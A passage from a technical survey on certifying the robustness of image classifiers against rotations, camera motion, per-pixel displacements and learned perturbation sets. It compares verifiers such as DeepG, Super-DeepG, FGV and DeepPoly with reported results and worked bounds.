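| Batten and colleagues | 6° | 91% | 28.3 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.7 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 |

DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU, so part of the speed-up comes from the hardware. The time for Batten and colleagues comes from their own paper, which describes ten pieces of 3 degrees each. Cohen and colleagues assume pieces of 6 degrees, which is the width you get by dividing a 60-degree range into ten.

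The extra lines add five percentage points at 6 degrees, but using narrower pieces adds more and takes less time. With pieces of 1 degree, the verifier verifies every image that the network classifies correctly. Batten and colleagues had advised against splitting because each piece needs its own run of the verifier. That is a strong objection when each run takes minutes, as with VENUS, but not when a GPU can run CROWN on many pieces in a fraction of a second.

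A CIFAR-10 network classified 74 of 100 images correctly, and Super-DeepG verified 65 of those 74 for rotations of ±10°. It took 1.9 seconds per image, compared with 2,390 seconds for DeepG.

Pixel boxes can compete with Super-DeepG if the pieces are narrow enough and the network is trained for them. FGV, a GPU method that uses boxes, verified 63.2% of CIFAR-10 images on such a network in 1.04 seconds per image. It needed 100,000 pieces, each 0.0002 degrees wide, to cover the full range. Super-DeepG verified 63.1% in 0.97 seconds per image with 1,600 pieces. On the MNIST network trained for FGV, FGV verified the same share of images as Super-DeepG and was about 85 times faster.

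On the CIFAR-10 network without this training, FGV verified at most 23%, even with ten million pieces and 443 seconds per image. In exact arithmetic, sufficiently narrow boxes should verify every robust image. Rounding may explain the limit, since each piece spans 0.000002 degrees, only about twice the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10.

Larger images are still difficult. On a TinyImageNet network from VNN-COMP 2024 that was not trained for rotations, Super-DeepG verified 18% of images for ±5°, at 3.7 seconds each. FGV verified 10% before running out of memory when the pieces became smaller.

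### Moving the camera

Rotations, shifts, scaling and shearing keep parallel lines parallel, but when a camera moves or turns sideways, parallel lines in the scene can converge in the picture. If the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway, a homography describes the change in the picture exactly. This map computes the two new coordinates of each position by dividing two linear functions of the old coordinates by a third.

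Durand and colleagues extend the piecewise-linear method to homographies, with up to six parameters for the camera's position and orientation. Computing a pixel's position under a homography requires a division, and if the denominator reaches zero, the pixel's position jumps and the slope has no finite bound. The correction step is therefore valid only on parameter ranges where the denominator stays away from zero.

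They report bounds up to 7% tighter than those of the earlier piecewise-linear method and running times up to 89% shorter. They also found systematic vulnerabilities to camera motion in networks from VNN-COMP and in a classifier that checks whether a runway is visible.

The model ignores parallax (the shift of near objects against far ones) and objects that block the view. If the camera turns without changing position, there is no parallax and the formula also holds for scenes that are not flat.

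### A separate displacement for every pixel

Heat haze or an uneven lens can move each part of an image in a different direction. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, let each pixel have its own displacement of at most δ pixels in each coordinate. They can also require the displacements of neighbouring pixels to differ by at most γ.

Without the limit γ, each pixel of a greyscale image can take any value in its interval regardless of the others, so the set is a box and the box formula is exact. With the limit, the box is too large, so Ruoss and colleagues bound each pixel by linear functions of its displacement and solve a linear program to minimize over all displacements that satisfy the limits.

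In their example, the margin is at least x1 − x0 − 0.125, with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25. The pixel intervals [0, 0.25] for x0 and [0.25, 0.75] for x1 give −0.125. Let v and w be the horizontal displacements of the two pixels. The linear functions x0 ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and x1 ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w turn the bound into

0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v.

If v and w can vary independently between −0.5 and 0.5, the minimum is still −0.125. Adding the constraint |v − w| ≤ 0.25 raises the minimum to 0.0625, which completes the proof. Linear functions of the parameters therefore help only if the pixels share parameters or a constraint links their parameters.

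On a small MNIST network with δ = 0.4, DeepPoly verified 6% of images without a limit on γ and 77% with γ = 0.001. An exact solver verified 89% without the limit, so DeepPoly's 6% is mostly due to loose bounds. On a CIFAR-10 network with 108,000 neurons, the limit γ = 0.1 raised the share DeepPoly verified from 72% to 76% but increased the time per image from 77 to 394 seconds. Splitting the parameter range is infeasible here because each pixel has two parameters.

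A rotation is a special case of such a displacement field, but the general method suits it poorly. For a rotation by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by sin θ. A 30-degree rotation therefore requires γ = 0.5, and it moves the corners of an MNIST image by more than eight pixels. A set with such loose limits contains far more than rotations. Ruoss and colleagues also recommend DeepG for rotations. They attribute the large γ to a singularity at the centre, but there is none, because the difference between neighbours is the same everywhere in the image.

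### Sets learned from data

Fog and changes in lighting have no simple formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the set from pairs of images that show the same scene before and after a change. They train a generator g that takes the original image x and a short vector z, called the latent code, and returns an altered image. The perturbation set is

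S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖2 ≤ ε}.

To verify a classifier over this set, one can put the generator in front of the classifier and start from the ℓ2 ball of latent codes. The last step applies the dual-norm formula in the latent space. The resulting linear bounds may be loose, because the generator is a nonlinear network that the verifier also has to relax, and CROWN's relaxations fit ℓ2 balls poorly. Chiu and colleagues mention sets of this kind as one reason to improve ℓ2 verification.

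*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) verifies classifiers in this way for learned shearing on MNIST and learned fog on CIFAR-10. Its method starts with the usual linear bounds on the sigmoid units. When the solver finds a counterexample that exists only because of these bounds, the method tightens them and tries again. The tightening increased the verified latent radius in all the tests and moderately increased the running time.

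Wong and Kolter instead obtain their certificates by randomized smoothing in the latent space. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that this gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Most of their results come from attacks, which don't prove robustness. For 12 common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and a latent radius of 3.9, a classifier trained against attacks on z had 66.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 37.2% for one trained directly on the corrupted images. Their text compares the 66% with 17.8%, but the 17.8% is for a radius of 10.2.

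Whatever the method, a guarantee over a learned set covers the images that the generator can produce, and real changes may fall outside it for two reasons:

- The latent radius may be too small. Wong and Kolter chose their radii from the distances of the encoded corruptions from the centre, and even the largest, 10.2, leaves out a quarter of them.
- The generator may not reproduce the real image exactly. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the average error of the closest generated image was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error per pixel, which they give as an example of a distance, a typical pixel is off by about 0.07, or 18/255. That is more than the 8/255 often used for ℓ∞ balls.

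A verifier can allow for differences between generated and real images by adding a ball around every generated image, which lowers the bound by the ball's radius times the dual norm of the coefficients on the pixels. The proof then covers every real image within that distance of a generated one. However, an average error on test images does not guarantee that a new real image will be within that distance.

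The error is easier to control when the generator only approximates a known formula. *veriFIRE* (2026) verifies an industrial wildfire detector against blur from its sensor. The manufacturer's blur model includes operations that verifiers do not support, so a small network replaces it. The network takes a horizontal offset, a vertical offset, a blur width and the brightness of the target, and produces a patch of 5 × 5 pixels that another layer inserts into the image. *veriFIRE* treats the network's error as negligible compared with the sensor's noise. If the error were proven never to exceed some η per pixel, subtracting η times the sum of the absolute values of the 25 pixel coefficients would make the bound valid for the manufacturer's formula.
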